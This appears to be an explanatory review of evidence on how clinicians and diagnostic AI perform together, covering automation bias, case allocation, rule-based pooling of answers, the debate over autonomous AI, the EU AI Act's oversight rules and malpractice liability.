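*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how double counting affects the team as AI improves. If the human and the AI share little information, the team does best until the AI improves enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human worse, a better one helps, and a still better one does best alone. With high overlap, the team never does best. The model assumes that people never get better at using the advice.

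### Dividing cases between the radiologist and the AI

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, it may be better to withhold the predictions from them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should read each case, given the AI's prediction. They assumed a radiologist's reading costs $10 and varied the cost of missing a finding.

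For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI. The AI helped radiologists most when it was confident that a finding was absent, but even then it was more accurate alone. Showing radiologists its predictions didn't save time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would work with the AI on many more cases.

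The calculation covers one finding at a time, and radiologists might read differently if they knew the easy cases had been left to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for generative AI.

### Accepting planted errors

Clinicians underweight AI advice on average, but they can still accept bad advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three vignettes.

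Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, even though they didn't have to.

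These averages include three vignettes with sound advice. If the errors did no damage there, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, at 28 points. If every planted error changed the leading diagnosis, a physician who copied all the advice would have got at most half of the vignettes right, so physicians who got 76% right must have avoided many of the errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. An AI that is wrong on half of its cases is also much less reliable than any a hospital would knowingly use.

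One possible remedy is to give physicians cues about how reliable each piece of advice is. For instance, Campagner and colleagues suggest that AI tools could highlight areas of high uncertainty to help users spot errors. If such cues raised overall scores, physicians might be rejecting more of the errors or making better use of the sound advice, so a trial would need to report the two separately.

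### Why more or less trust won't fix both problems

A clinician can dismiss good advice on one case because they have already settled on a diagnosis, and accept bad advice on the next because it sounds plausible. Both happened in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, where five specialists diagnosed 82 difficult endocrinology cases and then reviewed an AI system's answers. They left many of their own errors uncorrected and sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. All five ended up less accurate than the AI alone, scoring between 47.6% and 56.1% compared with the AI's 57.3%.

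Clinicians also differ in how often they reject the AI's findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully.

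Greater trust makes clinicians overrule the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier example with an AI that is 90% accurate, a clinician who trusted it completely would get 900 of the 1,000 cases right. One who trusted it less, and so corrected twice as many wrong answers and spoiled twice as many right ones as before, would get 870. As long as the rates of correcting and spoiling answers rise and fall together, no level of trust gets the team above 900. To exceed that, the clinician has to become better at telling *which* answers are wrong.

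More trust can also make double counting worse. The radiologist above should have lowered an estimate from 50% to 30%. Ignoring the overlap would instead raise it to about 53% if the AI's evidence got the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, and to 63% if it got full weight. Underweighting limits the damage from double counting, so training that only encourages radiologists to trust the AI could make their estimates worse.

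Clinicians who judge their own reliability well may gain more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists, this time covering 15 findings. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in this calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52. The evidence is fairly weak because the link was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses, including one that measured calibration differently. Matching confidence to accuracy on average is also easier than knowing which individual answers are wrong.

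### Pooling answers by rule

Another approach is to collect the clinician's answer before they see the AI's, then combine the two with a fixed rule. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted for 2,133 vignettes on an online platform. They gave the same vignettes to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for a ranked list of five diagnoses.

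The rule gives a diagnosis one point for being listed first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplies each source's points by a weight based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, then adds them up. Suppose a physician lists A then B, a model lists C then A, and both have equal weight. A gets 1.5 points, C gets 1 and B gets 0.5, so the combined answer is A.

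For all five models, combining one physician with the model was more accurate than using either alone, although four of the models were better than the average physician. Larger groups did better still.

Pooling worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. When both were wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis, so points for wrong answers were divided among different diagnoses while points for the right one added up.

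The radiologists also had useful information to add. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did not achieve that gain. In both settings, clinicians knew things that could have improved on the AI's answer, but some of that knowledge can be lost when one person weighs everything and makes the final judgement.

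Pooling one clinician's yes-or-no answer with one AI's can't beat both, because a weighted vote follows whichever has the larger weight. To do better, pooling needs ranked lists, probabilities or more people. Zöller and colleagues also simulated their groups from existing answers, and the platform may have favoured vignettes with educational value over routine cases. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so the benefit could be smaller with today's much stronger models.

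## Whether a clinician should have the final say

If clinicians lose part of the AI's advantage when they review its answers, a hospital might get more accurate diagnoses by skipping the review. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla (2026) make this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in *JAMA*. They expect AI alone to give better care than physicians do, even when the physicians use AI, in the parts of medicine that don't involve physical procedures.

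Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*, a synopsis for clinicians, one is chief executive of an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. This is a reason to look closely at which studies they rely on, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The argument against routine review

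Emanuel and colleagues say that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that when AI is consistently better than people, it also does better alone than with a person's help. If both claims hold, a clinician who reviews the AI's work will probably introduce more errors than they remove. Emanuel's group expects the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose skills. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports the group's forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

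The evidence cited for the first claim includes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, while primary care physicians did so 37% of the time. The evidence cited for the second claim is the 2024 GPT-4 diagnosis trial and the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments.

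They make an exception for radiology because, according to epocrates, AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. This is a little odd, since radiology supplies some of the better evidence for their own argument. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI was more accurate than most of them, and its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average.

They also treat old evidence unevenly. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they rely on another meta-analysis whose experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier, so many of those experiments tested even older AI. Age matters somewhat less for this second meta-analysis, because it is about how people use advice rather than how good the advice is. Still, people may use a fluent chatbot's advice differently from a bare prediction.

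### What the meta-analysis can support

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI teams did better than the human alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The gaps are in standard deviations (*g*), so results from tests with different scales can be averaged. The overall shortfall was 0.23, or about 4 points on the scale of the GPT-4 diagnosis trial. Where the AI was stronger, the shortfall was 0.54, or about 9 points.

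Neither shortfall is likely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.07 to 0.39 and from 0.37 to 0.71. But where the AI was stronger, teams still beat the human alone by 0.74. By a rough estimate, the AI's help closed a little more than half the gap between people's own level and the AI's.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis suggests why the relative strength of people and AI matters. The researchers kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

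The arithmetic of correcting and spoiling answers points the same way, so a shortfall is a reasonable prediction for a clinic where the AI is clearly stronger. There are several reasons why it is only a prediction:

- Nobody randomly assigned people to be stronger or weaker than the AI. Experiments where the AI was stronger may have differed in other ways, such as using crowdworkers instead of professionals.
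- Almost 98% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments and not from chance. An average across such different experiments is a weak guide to any one hospital.
- About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where teams fell short by 0.27. On open-ended tasks they came out ahead by 0.19, though the interval included zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Taking a history or managing diabetes over several years doesn't fit neatly into either group.
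- In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then decided. The results therefore say little about other ways of combining the two.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to look for better ways of combining people and AI, and they don't conclude that combining them is a bad idea.

### How accurate AI alone is now

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

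*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the benchmark worked. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

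This is closer to practice than a vignette that supplies all the findings, and the AI's lead is too large for grading to explain. But journals publish cases like these because they are hard, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient. The study compared the AI with individual physicians, not with specialist teams.

The study also had no arm in which physicians worked with the AI, so it can't show whether a physician's review would help or harm. If the AI is 83% accurate, a reviewer would improve on it only by correcting its errors at nearly five times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, the ratio is four. The study measured neither rate, and we can't infer them from the physicians' low scores. Physicians may find it much easier to spot a flaw in a completed work-up than to reach a diagnosis from two sentences, or they may find a polished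 wrong answer harder to doubt.

Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The study would use real patients instead of simulated cases, but it would not show whether physician review improves or worsens the system's assessments unless the researchers add a group of physicians who see its output.

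### Better scores and better care

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects care without a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The association's August 2026 framework lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among physicians' lasting duties. The AMA represents doctors, so it also has an interest in keeping them involved.

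This reply mostly doesn't address the accuracy claim. A patient may want a physician to explain a diagnosis, examine them and help them choose a treatment even if software made the diagnosis. The physician can do all of this without the power to overrule the software. Whyte's example of a patient with chest pain in an emergency room is a better argument for having clinicians present than for having them check every AI diagnosis.

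The physician Sumant Ranji raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Ranji points out that hospitals have spent decades measuring whether clinicians follow recommended steps, and have found that doing better on those measures doesn't always help patients. Many of the studies that favour AI alone similarly score separate steps, such as choosing a test, and often use simulated patients.

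Ranji's example is a randomised trial, in Kenyan primary care clinics, of a decision-support system built on a language model. Clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans better with the system, but it did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

Clinicians stayed in charge in that trial and used the system for support, so it tests whether AI improves clinicians' care, not whether AI alone would do better or worse. Emanuel and colleagues could even argue that clinicians failed to act on good advice. Alternatively, the advice may have changed clinicians' notes more than their actions, or most patients may have been likely to recover either way. The result does show that better documentation, and perhaps better vignette scores, can fail to improve patients' outcomes.

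Ranji asks for real-world comparisons of outcomes, safety and patient experience before AI replaces clinicians or clinician-AI teams. The same standard applies to human review. A hospital that requires a physician to approve every AI diagnosis usually has no outcome evidence for that requirement either.

### Other ways to divide the work

There are options between having clinicians review everything and having them review nothing. Pranav Rajpurkar, first author of the CheXaid study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models. The table compares these models with universal review and the rule-based pooling discussed earlier. The weaknesses it lists are inferences from the designs.

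| Arrangement | Who makes the diagnosis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Clinician, after seeing the AI's answer | Clinician may spoil right answers or accept wrong ones |
| AI first | Radiologist, after AI prepares the patient's background from the records | AI may leave out something important |
| Doctor first | Radiologist, before AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up | AI doesn't help with a finding the radiologist misses |
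| Case allocation | AI for some cases, a radiologist for others, both for the rest | Nobody catches the AI's errors in the cases it handles alone |
| Pooling by rule | A fixed formula that combines separate answers | Clinician still has to assess every case |

Dividing cases between AI and clinicians departs furthest from having a clinician review every case. In Rajpurkar and Topol's example, AI clears normal scans and passes abnormal ones to a radiologist. The calculation from the experiment with 227 radiologists also favoured dividing cases, but the best division depended on how serious a missed finding was considered to be.

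Hospitals have little direct evidence to go on. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned parts of a task to the human or the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes. They also say current evidence doesn't favour complete automation, a position quite different from the *JAMA* paper's.

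### What review is meant to achieve

So far the comparison has been about average accuracy. If that is the only goal and the AI is clearly stronger, having a clinician review every case looks hard to defend. But a hospital might accept lower average accuracy to get fewer disastrous errors. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can do extreme harm.

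The earlier example of a 90% accurate AI shows how this could work. Its reviewer corrected 30 of its 100 errors but changed 45 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell. Now suppose that 5 of the 100 errors are severe, each 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one, and that the reviewer's 30 corrections include 4 of them. If the 45 new errors are all ordinary, and an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 195 units to 134. If all 30 corrections had been of ordinary errors, harm would have risen to 210.

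The case for this kind of review therefore depends on whether clinicians are especially good at spotting severe errors. The trials described above are far too small to show whether they are. If severe errors occurred in 1 case in 200 and review halved them, a study would need more than 9,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Review can also serve to make someone answerable when a patient is harmed. The reviewer doesn't have to improve accuracy for this purpose, but does need enough time and information to disagree. A physician who approves hundreds of AI reports a day may carry the blame without having much control. A law could also hold the developer or the hospital responsible, so the need for accountability doesn't by itself settle who should make the diagnosis.

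### Legal pressure on the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which reduced accuracy more in the clinical datasets where teams did worse than the AI.

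Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every diagnosis. This could leave room for dividing cases between clinicians and AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and the European Commission later proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, makers of such devices don't yet have to comply.

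Malpractice law may already affect how clinicians review AI output. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered two cases, one where a radiologist missed a brain bleed and one where a radiologist missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate.

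In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors punish doctors for correctly overruling AI. But a radiologist can't know in advance whether the AI is right, so the legally safe response to a flag is to order another scan, even when the radiologist thinks the AI is mistaken. That would catch some disease that would otherwise be missed, but it would also cause more false alarms and make the radiologist a less independent check on the AI.

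In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products cause harm. It also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose performance data. Disclosure might help physicians in court, if real jurors respond to error rates as the mock jurors did. But it is hard to see how physicians can keep the final say over AI while passing on much of the liability for its mistakes.

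### Whether people can find the AI's errors

Selective review needs a way to choose which cases a person should see. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious method, passing cases to people when the AI is unsure. Their 1,886 items covered specialist knowledge, factual questions, long documents and detecting deception, but none were clinical. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered them.

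The researchers left 300 items out of the routing analysis because the AI got nearly all of them right. On the items in the final test, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority answer from people scored 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of these items, which is roughly 29% of the ones the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew when to switch to the human answer could have raised accuracy to about 78%.

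The best routing method reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone, and the study was too small to distinguish that from no gain. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little use for identifying the items where people could help.

Showing people the AI's answers didn't solve the problem. For a set of low-confidence items, Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

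In one of the three deception datasets, people slightly outperformed the AI (83.3% to 81.7%), yet across all three, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital that sent clinicians only the cases its AI was unsure about could therefore miss severe errors, so it would also need to have them check some of the confident answers, chosen at random or because a mistake would be especially harmful. Results could be better in a clinic, since clinicians working in their own field could do better than members of the public, and a model trained to estimate the probability of a disease may signal its uncertainty more reliably than a chatbot reporting its own confidence.
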